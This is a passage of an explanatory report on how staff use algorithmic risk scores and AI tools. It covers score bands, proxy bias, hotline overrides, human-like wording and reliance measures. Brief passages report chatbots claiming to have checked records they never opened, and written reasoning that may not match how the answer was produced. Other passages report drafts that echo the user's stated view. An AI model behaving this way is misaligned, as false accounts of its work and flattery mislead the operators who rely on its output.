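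Score bands create a different problem. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software gives each call a score from 1 to 20. The scores are ventiles, so each covers a twentieth of the cases the developers ranked. They show where a case ranks, but not how likely the outcome is.

If the benefits office used ventiles, each band would contain 500 claims. Even if all 100 frauds were in band 20, only 20% of its claims would be fraudulent. Suppose instead that 70 frauds are in band 20, 20 in band 19 and the other 10 in lower bands. The fraud rate then rises from 4% in band 19 to 14% in band 20, but by at most two percentage points between band 1 and band 18.

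The Allegheny score also combined different predictions. For every child in the family, the software estimated the risk of removal from home and the risk of another referral, but it showed only the highest score. A score of 19 could therefore refer to either risk and to any child in the family.

### What a standard warning can do

Leslie drafted an "Implementation Disclaimer" to accompany every explanation an operator receives. It says the results should assist the operator's judgement, not replace it or be its only basis. It also warns that errors are unavoidable and that population-level data "do not refer specifically to the actual circumstances and abilities" of the person concerned. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on decisions without meaningful human involvement, similarly warns that what is true of much of a population may not be true of an individual.

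The disclaimer could mislead operators in one respect, because the Smiths' score does depend on their own income, referrals and criminal record. Data on other families only determines how much each detail counts. A care worker who worries about a criminal record is also generalising from other people with records, usually from far fewer cases than the model uses. The fact that a score is a generalisation is therefore not a reason to ignore it.

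The wording is also the same in every case, so it cannot help an operator decide which scores to doubt. Adding the number of past flags that proved correct would make it more useful.

### How a proxy carries inequality into a score

The last misjudgement on the ICO's list is neglecting social patterns beyond the statistical result. A well-known example comes from American hospitals, which use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

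The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, without using race, and the hospital treated cost as a proxy for medical need. By that measure it worked well, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But at the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 against 3.8).

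The discrepancy arose because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including discrimination, lower trust in the health system, and transport, work and childcare problems that make it harder for poor patients to see a doctor. Lower past spending led to lower scores, which reduced access to extra help. If equally ill patients had equal access, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified automatically, rather than 17.7%.

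Doctors did little to correct this. They decided whether to enrol patients and could see further information about many of them. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each score band would have given 18.3%, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect too little treatment in the past. It also points out that the study covered one algorithm at one centre, but the manufacturer found the same problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. The bias fell by 84% when the manufacturer and the researchers worked together to predict a combination of health and cost instead.

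The Smiths' model also uses a proxy, because it treats being taken into care as a measure of coming to harm. This could mislead it even if 50 children were in danger in each of two groups, one of 1,000 poor families and one of 1,000 rich ones. If officials find and act on 40 of the cases among the poor families and 20 among the rich ones, poverty will appear to double the risk in the records. A model fitted to those records will reproduce the error, and a test on similar records will appear to confirm it.

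A care worker who marked down the score of every poor family to correct for this would be applying another group generalisation, and would have to guess the size of the correction. Analysts are better placed to measure the problem and change what the model predicts. In an individual case, the care worker can find out how the important entries came to be on file. A referral from a teacher who saw bruises is different from one that exists only because the family was already in regular contact with officials.

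### The broken leg

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl described a case in which anyone should override a formula. The formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. The formula does not include broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred in the data. Anyone who knows about the leg should predict that the professor will stay at home.

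The example is convincing because the fact is easy to verify, missing from the formula and almost decisive. Most facts that operators discover are weaker. Meehl later warned, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, that clinicians left to themselves find too many exceptions to the formula.

Staff can use odds to work out how much a new fact should change a probability. The Smiths' 90% is odds of 9 to 1 that the child will go into care. To reduce this to even odds (50%), a fact would have to be nine times as common among similar families whose children stay at home as among those whose children go into care. A fact that was three times as common would reduce the probability only to 75%.

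An operator can also accept a score and still not follow the recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that risk is only one consideration when hotline staff decide whether to investigate. For example, a recent investigation of the same family might make another one unnecessary even if the score is correct.

### When hotline staff saw faulty scores

Allegheny County introduced its software in August 2016. If the software scored the predicted risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating. The county later discovered that a technical fault had given some calls the wrong score, often because a database query wrongly returned zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and checked how staff had responded to the wrong ones.

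Staff investigated 66% of all cases that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. Except in the highest band, staff did not clearly correct scores that were too high. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case or provided services for more than half of the group whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

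A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the model should have shown, and the model itself could be wrong about a family. The 57% figure is also hard to interpret, because some of those cases may have deserved an investigation for other reasons. The study does show that staff used information besides the displayed score in cases involving real families.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that this was possible because staff could hear the allegations and look up the original records, which the fault had not changed. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. Staff hired later might not do as well, which is a reason to have new operators practise on cases without a score.

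These conditions may also explain why the hotline staff corrected more than Obermeyer's doctors did. Anyone who opens the record can spot a wrong zero, but unequal spending on healthcare shows up only when someone compares many patients, and each patient's file may look normal.

### Telling circumstances from prejudice

Advising operators to consider the individual can let prejudice influence their decisions. An operator who dislikes a family can justify acting on that dislike by citing "context". In Kentucky, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same scores. Individual judgement doesn't always increase inequality, however. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such pattern in Allegheny County. After the software was introduced there, investigations of Black children fell slightly and investigations of white children rose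 slightly, while neighbourhood poverty made no clear difference to investigations of the highest-risk cases.

Operators can test a reason for an override by writing it down and answering four questions:

- **Is it a fact about this person that someone else could check?** An impression, or a belief about people like them, does not qualify.
- **Is it missing from the model, or recorded wrongly?** Otherwise the score already takes it into account.
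- **Is there good reason to think that it changes the chance of the outcome, and by enough to change the decision?**
- **Would the operator give it the same weight for someone of another race, class or neighbourhood?**

Here is how the test would apply to some possible reasons for overriding the Smiths' score.

| Reason | Result |
|---|---|
| Court papers show that the criminal record came from a political demonstration | A valid reason, but removing the record only lowers the score from 90% to 86% |
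| Messages show that the neighbour invented both referrals | A valid reason, which lowers the score to 54%, or 44% together with the court papers |
| "They seem like a decent family" | Fails, because nobody can check it and it may only mean that they resemble the care worker |
| "Families on that estate cover for each other" | Fails, because it is a claim about a group |

The recalculated scores are only a rough guide, because a family with two false referrals is not quite the same as a family with none. But 44% is below the model's threshold of 50%, so the two valid reasons together would remove the flag. The care worker would still have to assess whether the child is safe.

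Prejudice can still affect decisions that pass this test if it influences which families get a careful hearing. A care worker might ask for court papers only when the parents are polite and educated. Every override would then be based on a fact, but other families with equally good explanations would keep their high scores. To prevent this, the council can require staff to make the same enquiries about every family above a given score. It can also compare how often staff override the same score for different groups, and how those cases turn out.

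## Describing the system without human-like terms

The ICO does not explain its advice to avoid human-like terms in training, but critics offer three reasons. They argue that these terms make people trust a tool more than its performance warrants, lead operators to expect the tool to make the same mistakes a person would, and shift responsibility from people to the machine. Researchers have tested the claims about trust and responsibility in experiments and found mostly small, mixed or no effects.

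### What counts as human-like

An anthropomorphic description is wording or design that presents a system as having human traits such as understanding, intention or feeling. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, sort the wording into four kinds:

- words for thinking, such as "knows" and "believes";
- words for independent action, such as "chooses" and "monitors";
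- biological metaphors, such as "neurons";
- words for communication, such as "tells" and "asks".

Training materials also give software human roles, such as "assistant" or "colleague". Everett and colleagues' trial of AI diagnosis has "From tool to teammate" in its title.

Inie and colleagues distinguish how a system is described from how it is designed, which can include a name, a face, a voice or a chatbot's use of "I". A trainer can change how a course describes a system, but usually cannot stop a vendor's product from producing sentences such as "I've looked at the file".

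Some human-like words are also technical terms. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic polysemy in AI discourse*, argue that words such as "hallucination" and "agent" combine a narrow technical meaning with a broader everyday one. How such words are understood therefore depends on the reader. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) points out that an AI researcher who reads that a model "answers" a question will probably know what the metaphor means. A new care worker may not understand it that way.

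*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the word "hallucination" could suggest a system that normally perceives reality and has briefly lost its grip on it. An operator misled by the word might treat a false sentence as a passing lapse. "Text that the file does not support" is duller, but it makes clear what the operator should check.

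### Why people describe machines this way

*On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) gives the standard psychological account of why people attribute human traits to things that aren't human. It lists three causes. People know more about human minds than about most other things, so this knowledge comes to mind first. They want to explain and predict what is around them, and human motives offer an easy explanation. They also want company, and look for it in objects when they lack it elsewhere.

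A care worker who sees an unexplained 90% is in the first two situations. "The computer is worried about this family" explains the number to someone who knows nothing about logistic regression. If the theory is right, banning the phrase would leave the care worker still needing an explanation, and showing them how the weights add up would provide one.

The habit may also be very old. Freire and colleagues describe a theory that human ancestors did better by suspecting a mind too often than too seldom, since mistaking a bush for a predator is less dangerous than the reverse. Grammar may reinforce the habit, as in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", where the verb presents the program as a speaker. Freire and colleagues add that knowing a chatbot is software may not stop people from responding to it as if it had a mind.

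### Whether human-like terms raise trust

Some experiments have found that people trust machines more when the machines have human-like features. Waytz and colleagues (2014) put people in a driving simulator with a self-driving car, and those whose car also had a name, a gender and a voice trusted it more. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites this result along with a robot study in which anthropomorphism was one of the strongest predictors of trust and compliance. However, a car that talks is a much stronger human-like cue than a verb in a training manual.

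*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) reports a test closer to office work, in which 1,256 people asked a chatbot for investment advice. The chatbot had either a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or a code such as "bot#156", and a friendly or machine-like style. The researchers assigned the eight resulting versions at random.

The friendly style made the chatbot seem only 0.29 points more human on a seven-point scale. The photo added about 0.20, and the name made no difference. None of the three cues, alone or combined, clearly changed how much people trusted the chatbot.

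People who saw the chatbot as more human did trust it more, whichever version they had used. Reani and colleagues treat this as evidence that perceived human-likeness increases trust. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the cues, so the link may have another cause. For example, people who like chatbots may rate them as both more human and more trustworthy. The link was weaker among people who said they knew more about finance, which suggests that knowing the subject may partly protect people from trusting a chatbot because it seems human.

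The effect of human-like design on trust may also depend on culture. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) measured trust with questions and with a game in which people could send some of their 100 points to an AI. The researchers tripled whatever a participant sent, and the AI's output determined how much was returned. More human-like designs made people see the AI as more human, but their effect on trust varied around the world.

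These studies changed the product, but a trainer usually changes only how it is described. Inie and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the description. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal tools, and wrote two short pitches for each product, one human-like and one plain. Each of the 954 participants saw one product in each pair described in human-like terms and the other in plain terms. They then answered one or both of two questions: which product they would trust more, and which would give users better output.

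People chose the human-like pitch in 51% of the choices about trust and 51% of those about output. Chance could explain both results, since people would choose that pitch half the time if wording had no effect. Some products were exceptions. For example, people preferred human-like pitches for recommendation software and personal assistants, and in one of the two studies they preferred plain ones for drones.

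Those exceptions should be treated with caution, like any cluster of results picked out afterwards. Eight pairs, two studies and two questions make 32 comparisons. Five were significant, when one or two would be expected by chance. Some of these effects may be real, but they do not all point in the same direction. The participants also never used the products, and had to pick one of each pair even if they trusted neither.

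Longer texts had no clear effect either. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. One version described how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other mentioned "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers compared people's answers before and after reading on 13 measures, including whether AI would replace doctors and whether safety testing works.

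On 12 of the 13, the data favoured little or no difference between the two versions, and the last was inconclusive. This is stronger evidence than failing to find an effect, because the statistical method can also show when the data are too weak to decide. A separate group read articles about the dangers of AI and became more negative about its impact on society and less confident in safety testing. A single reading session could therefore change opinions, but the content seems to have mattered more than the choice of verbs. Hou and colleagues note that repeated exposure over months could still have an effect.

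The name of the technology may matter more than the verbs used to describe it, though its effect is not always the one critics expect. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) showed each of 397 people one of ten terms. "Artificial intelligence" seemed more human-like than most of the other terms, and more competent than "decision support system" or "sophisticated statistical model".

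In a second study, 622 people read about a system, or a human manager, that either assigned maintenance work or evaluated staff from recordings of their phone calls. People generally trusted the system more when it was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence", although they saw AI as more human. Ratings also depended on the task, with "sophisticated statistical model" rated highest for evaluating staff and lowest for assigning maintenance. The systems in these stories made decisions without human involvement, so the results may differ for tools that only give advice.

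### Beliefs about a chatbot and use of its answers

People's beliefs about a system do not always match how they use its output. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, made three videos, each about five minutes long, and showed each to a different group. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools for certain tasks, and the third presented them as possible companions. A fourth group saw no video.

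In the first study, with 470 people, the companion video made participants attribute more mental capacities, such as having intentions, to the models. But they trusted the models' output less than those who had seen the tool video (4.31 against 4.77 on a seven-point scale).

In the second study, 604 people answered eight obscure factual questions with the help of prepared answers from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by stating that people could dive at a sunken city and then that the authorities had banned diving there. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the video they had seen did not clearly affect this rate.

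The machine video did help with contradictions. On average, agreement with Theta fell from 85% for consistent answers to 62% for contradictory ones. Among people who had seen the machine video, it fell from 87% to 57%. This is the best evidence that describing a system mechanically can make people more careful. However, the video also explained how the models work, so that explanation, rather than the avoidance of human terms, may have caused the improvement. And because participants could not be expected to know the right answers, the study cannot show whether the video would help an expert catch an answer that was coherent but wrong.

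The effect may also depend on which human traits people attribute to a system. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), who asked people which mental capacities ChatGPT had and measured how readily they took its advice. People who credited it with more intelligence, including knowledge, memory and reasoning, took more advice. Those who credited it with more emotion took slightly less, and belief in its consciousness was not linked to taking more.

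Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, found a similar division when 270 Reddit users judged an AI assistant. Once the researchers accounted for how intelligent the assistant seemed, people who saw it as more human also saw it as more benevolent, but not reliably as more able or honest. Neither study shows that these beliefs caused the trust. If they did, a trainer should worry more about describing a system as "expert" than as "friendly", and many checks for human-like language would miss "expert" because it doesn't refer to feelings.

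Human-like wording can reduce excessive trust. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictitious AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

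That shows that a blanket ban on first-person wording could remove a useful warning. It does not prove that "I" works better than "it", since the difference between the two phrasings might also be chance. The warning helps only if it appears mainly on answers that are more likely to be wrong.

People can also trust software too much when it has no human-like features. The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine were responding to an ordinary alarm. Removing human-like terms from the course would therefore leave most causes of automation bias in place.

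### Expecting a person's mistakes

The concern about errors is more about prediction than trust. *Is Artificial Intelligence Made in Humanity's Image?* (Carchidi, 2022) uses the example of military software for "target recognition". A person recognises things using sight, memory and reasoning, and can often do so in unfamiliar situations. The software depends on its data and programming, which may be inadequate for a new situation. Someone who takes "recognition" literally may expect the software to handle new situations as a person would.

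The same problem could arise in an office. Operators have spent years learning what mistakes their colleagues make, and some of that experience does not apply to AI tools.

| What the operator notices | With a colleague | With a tool |
|---|---|---|
| A fluent, detailed account of a case | The colleague has probably read the file | A language model can write one from an incomplete file |
| A very unusual family | The colleague may hesitate or ask for help | A scoring formula returns a number as precise as any other |
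| One careless mistake | It probably affects one case | A faulty database query can affect many cases |
| An apology after a correction | The colleague will probably try not to repeat the mistake | The same error may return in the next case |

Direct evidence that wording causes such false expectations is scarce. Langer and colleagues asked their first group how well a system would do 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, compared with a person. Calling the system "artificial intelligence", a "robot" or a "statistical model" made no significant difference to the answers. The researchers suspect that the comparison with a person may have led people to group all the systems together as "not human". They also did not ask what kinds of mistake people expected.

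People have misleading ideas about machines as well. One participant in Inie and colleagues' study preferred a money app to an email assistant because computers are "better with numbers than texts". Another assumed that a tool for checking skin would make fewer errors because it compared photographs. Neither description contained evidence for these beliefs. Removing human terms may leave an operator with a different stereotype, so a course still has to describe the errors the tool makes.

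Carchidi's remedy is to teach military staff some cognitive science so that they understand how much human recognition involves. That would suit people who evaluate new systems, but a care worker with half a day for training would probably learn more from studying ten of the tool's past errors.

### Who gets the blame

The sentence "The system decided to remove the child" leaves out the people who chose the tool, set its threshold and acted on its flag. The American think tank Brookings argues that saying a system "decided" makes responsibility look more ambiguous than saying a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations.

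Experiments partly support this. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes research by Joo, who asked people how much they blamed an AI, its programmer, the company behind it or the government for a moral wrong. Some participants also read the AI's name, age, height and hobby. People blamed the AI considerably more when they saw its mind as more human.

When people had to divide the blame between the parties, they tended to give the company less, but when they rated each party separately, they blamed the company as much as before. Someone who has 100 points of blame to divide and gives 30 to the AI has only 70 left for the others, even if they seem no less guilty. The experiments therefore show that a human-like AI attracts blame, but they don't clearly show that people excuse anyone else.

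Ordinary human-like verbs may be too weak to have this effect. Hou and colleagues asked people to rank how responsible the user, the developer and the AI were for various harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Reading about AI in human-like language made little or no difference to the rankings. But Freire and colleagues cite a study by Petersen and Almor in which whether AI was presented as an agent or an instrument affected how people divided responsibility between the AI and its creators.

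Calling the system a tool does not always stop people from holding it responsible for results. PsyPost (2023) reports an experiment by Longin and colleagues on drivers who consulted an AI assistant. Participants insisted that the assistant was just a tool, yet held it partly responsible for the driver's success or failure. They did not hold a device without AI responsible in this way. A trainee could likewise say in a test that "the model is only a tool" and still feel less responsible for the result.

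Most of this research asked onlookers to assign blame, but a training course needs to affect how operators see their own responsibility. The judges in Kentucky appear to have placed some of the blame on a risk recommendation, even though it had no name or personality. Institutional approval of a tool may matter more here than whether it seems human. Legal responsibility does not depend on how a training manual words its description of the tool.

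### The case for some human terms

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, a person works out its behaviour from its parts and the laws of physics. From the design stance, they assume it will do what it was designed to do. From the intentional stance, they treat it as having beliefs and goals and predict that it will act on them.

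Freire and colleagues give Dennett's example of a chess program. Nobody can predict its next move by following the electricity through its circuits, but a player who thinks that it "wants" to protect its queen may predict the move quite well. The player can use the word without taking a view on whether the program has real desires. On this account, a human term is justified if people who use it make better predictions than people who do not.

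This argument is stronger for today's general-purpose chatbots, because their developers deliberately train them towards a character described in writing. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document called a constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic explains why Claude should act in certain ways and asks it to put safety first when its aims conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec also describes how its models should behave and includes honesty among its principles.

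If such training works even in part, words like "honest" or "cautious" summarise patterns that would take a long time to list. For example, someone who expects a model to be cautious may correctly predict that it will recommend a further check. But the documents describe what the developers want, which may not match how a model behaves. An organisation should test whether its own tool is cautious before telling staff that it is. Freire and colleagues also mention Shanahan and colleagues' suggestion to think of a chatbot's dialogue as role-play. An operator can then use the character to predict the text without assuming that anyone feels what the text expresses.

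Describing a system as "just statistics" also has risks. Some of Inie and colleagues' participants did not realise that the plain pitches were about AI. One read that an email assistant used "automatic pattern matching" and trusted it "more than any AI". Another assumed from the plain wording that a legal tool did not use neural networks, and thought it would be more accurate as a result. People who are wary of AI may be less cautious about a tool if their course avoids calling it AI.

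The phrase "just statistics" can also encourage distrust. A care worker who hears a score described this way may feel free to ignore it, even though it is more accurate than their own judgement. For language models, the phrase is true in a sense but leaves out a lot. Freire and colleagues describe a model that Li and colleagues trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and altering that representation changed the moves it predicted. Freire and colleagues do not regard this as proof of human-like understanding, but "it only predicts the next word" would be a poor guide to what such a model can do.

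Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object even to saying that a system answers questions or makes mistakes. They would instead name who uses the system, for what, and with which input and output. They would also replace "good at", which implies skill, with "good for". Naming the user and the task is useful in any course, but avoiding "mistake" seems less useful because operators need a short word for wrong output.

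### A score and a chatbot need different words

Dennett's test gives different results for a score and a chatbot. An operator who wants to know how the Smiths would score without the two referrals can redo the sum and get an exact answer. Saying "the model is suspicious of the family" cannot improve on that answer, and it wrongly implies that a good explanation from the parents might change the score, which changes only if someone changes an entry.

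Nobody can do the same calculation by hand for a language model that drafts a summary, so rough descriptions of its behaviour are more valuable, and some of the best use human-like terms. For example, "It tends to go along with what you tell it" fits the way the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial echoed the doctors' diagnoses, and it reminds operators to keep their own opinion out of the request.

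Other human terms fail the same test. If a chatbot produces the sentence "I have checked the records", an operator might infer that it opened them. Some products do retrieve records, and a log can show which ones, but others only generate the sentence. Saying that a chatbot "explained its reasoning" suggests that the written steps show how it produced the answer, but they may not accurately reflect the computation.

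A chatbot's design will keep prompting such inferences after the course ends. Experience with its errors may counteract some of this. In Chen and colleagues' second study, people who had seen the companion video attributed less intelligence to language models if they had already worked through Theta's unreliable answers, but they did not attribute fewer emotional capacities to the models.

### Rewriting a training passage

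Small changes can make a sentence more precise. *AnthroScore* (2024) recommends replacing "the model struggles with X" with a statement that its performance is poor in that setting. For an operator, a figure would be better still. Suppose a council has bought both a risk score and a drafting tool, and introduces them to new care workers like this:

> Meet Ada, your new AI teammate. Ada reads each family's file, understands what is going on and decides whether a child is at risk. She learns from every case. She also writes you a summary and explains her thinking. If you disagree, just tell her and she'll think again.

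A better version names the input, the operation, the output and the known errors of each tool:

> You will use two programs. The first calculates a risk score from entries in the family's file, such as income, earlier referrals and a parent's criminal record. It does not use your visit notes. It multiplies each entry by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into an estimated probability that the council will take the child into care within six months. It flags the child if the probability is above 50%. In tests, 14 of every 100 flagged children did not go into care, and 16 of every 100 children who did go into care were not flagged. The program gives a false referral the same weight as a true one. The second program is a language model that drafts a summary from the file and anything you type. It generates the text piece by piece, using probabilities fitted to a very large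 body of writing. The draft can omit facts from the file and include others that are not in it. The reasons in the draft may not be the ones that shaped it. The draft tends to match any view you have typed, so it is better to request the summary before typing your own. If you object and the text changes, the new version may be no better and should also be checked against the file.

The new passage is much longer, mostly because the original contained no information about errors. It also corrects several false predictions that readers could make from the original. "Reads each family's file" could suggest that the score reflects the visit notes. "Learns from every case" suggests that the score will improve by itself, but the model's weights stay the same until someone refits it. "Decides whether a child is at risk" hides both what the model predicts and who makes the decision. "Ada" and "she"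 lead operators to treat two programs with different errors as one person.

"Agree" is a human term, but it stays because it helps operators predict something they can act on. "The output shifts towards opinions in the input" supports the same prediction, but fewer people would remember it. The council should check that the prediction holds for its product. Staff could submit the same 20 files twice, once with a note that the family seems safe and once with a note that it seems dangerous, and compare the drafts. If the notes make no difference, the council should remove the sentence.

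## How success is measured, and what courses achieve

An organisation still has to check whether an accurate course changes what operators do. Feedback forms and quiz scores are the easiest results to collect, but they record opinions and knowledge rather than decisions. Average accuracy is a better measure, but it can rise simply because operators accept more of the tool's output.

### Opinions, knowledge and accuracy

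A feedback form can show that staff found a course clear or feel ready to use the tool, but feeling ready is a poor guide to performance. Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test to solve with ChatGPT. On average, participants overestimated their score by about four problems. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people with more AI literacy (knowledge of how AI works and how to use it) overestimated themselves more. This does not prove that AI courses cause overconfidence, because confident people may be more drawn to AI. But managers should not assume that the staff who know most about AI are the best judges of their own work with it.

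A quiz can identify staff who have not understood the material, but a good score doesn't show that someone will apply it. A care worker can define automation bias correctly and still read the Smiths' file looking for whatever explains the 90%. Kahneman and Tversky observed the illusion of validity even in people who knew about it.

Questionnaires about trust are no better. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. They point out that people may express high trust in a system just because it agrees with them, whether or not it is right.

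Average accuracy measures decisions, but it can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right 75% of the time, presented in different ways by different interfaces. With one interface, they followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice.

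The share of advice that participants handled appropriately was therefore about 62% with the first interface and 67% with the second. Participants were no better at telling right advice from wrong with the second interface, but they followed the AI more often, which raises the share when most of the advice is right. With an AI that was right only 40% of the time, the share would have been slightly lower with the second interface than with the first. A course that only encouraged staff to trust an accurate tool would similarly raise their average accuracy.

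### Two rates instead of one

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that separate these behaviours. For both, operators must record an answer before they see the tool's.

- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases in which the operator was wrong at first and the tool was right. It is the share of these in which the operator switched to the tool's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases in which the operator was right at first and the tool was wrong. It is the share of these in which the operator kept their own answer.

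An operator who always recognised the better answer would score 100% on both measures. One who accepted all of the tool's advice would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who ignored the tool would score the reverse.

Both measures leave out cases in which the operator and the tool made the same mistake independently. Raees and Papangelis explain that older measures count these cases as over-reliance, even though the advice did not change the operator's decision. In Guo and colleagues' trial of lung diagnosis, such cases made up 81 of the 93 matching errors.

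Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied the two rates to 46 physicians, who each answered 16 questions about skin disease on their own. After answering each question, they saw an answer from CORA, a system in which a language model searches medical texts and cites passages from them. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

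In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physician switched in 110 of them, a relative AI reliance of 64.3%. In another 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the correct answer in 31 of them, a relative self-reliance of 64.6%.

The same counts show how accurate the physicians would have been if they had used CORA differently.

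| Use of CORA's answers | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore all of them | 0% | 100% | 70.8% |
| What physicians did | 64.3% | 64.6% | 82.6% |
| Accept all of them | 100% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Accept only the correct ones | 100% | 100% | 94.0% |

Physicians would have scored five points higher by accepting all of CORA's advice, even though they would have given up all 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. A course that taught them never to check CORA's advice would therefore have counted as a success if average accuracy were the only measure.

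Greater resistance to wrong advice can also come with lower overall accuracy. Suppose a course led physicians to keep 41 of the 48 correct answers instead of 31, but to adopt only 93 of CORA's 171 corrections instead of 110. Relative self-reliance would rise from 65% to 85%, while overall accuracy would fall by about one percentage point. The course could still be worthwhile if abandoning a correct diagnosis usually did more harm than failing to correct a wrong one.

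The two overall rates were almost equal, but they varied greatly with how physicians judged the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own correct answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct, so telling operators to "check the sources" may not be enough. They need practice in deciding whether a source proves the claim or is only about the same subject.

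The groups are small (23 and 25 cases), so the true figure behind the 34.8% could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. Physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to call a passage supportive. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, as they would need to do to find out whether the citations caused the switches.

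### Trained doctors who received wrong advice

In the best-known trial of people who have taken an AI course, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary medical resources, but did not have to. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive error-free recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations that contained errors for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, which MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*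 reproduces, describes the errors as subtle but detectable by a trained doctor.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These figures come from the preprint and are averages over all six cases. If both groups of physicians did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the wrong advice lowered the reasoning score by about 23 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so most of those it misled had chosen to consult it.

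Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. But the trial cannot show how much the training helped, because both groups had received it. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, made the course a condition of taking part. The results are compatible with the course having reduced physicians' vulnerability to wrong advice, left it unchanged or increased it. If the same errors would have lowered untrained physicians' scores by 25 points, the course prevented almost half of the damage. If untrained physicians would have lost 14 points, as the trained ones did, the course had no effect, and if they would have lost only 10, it made physicians more vulnerable.

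The trial also did not include physicians who worked without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm of wrong advice with the loss of good advice, as in the mammography experiment. Errors in half of the cases are far more than a useful tool would make, and ChatGPT-4o is now an old model.

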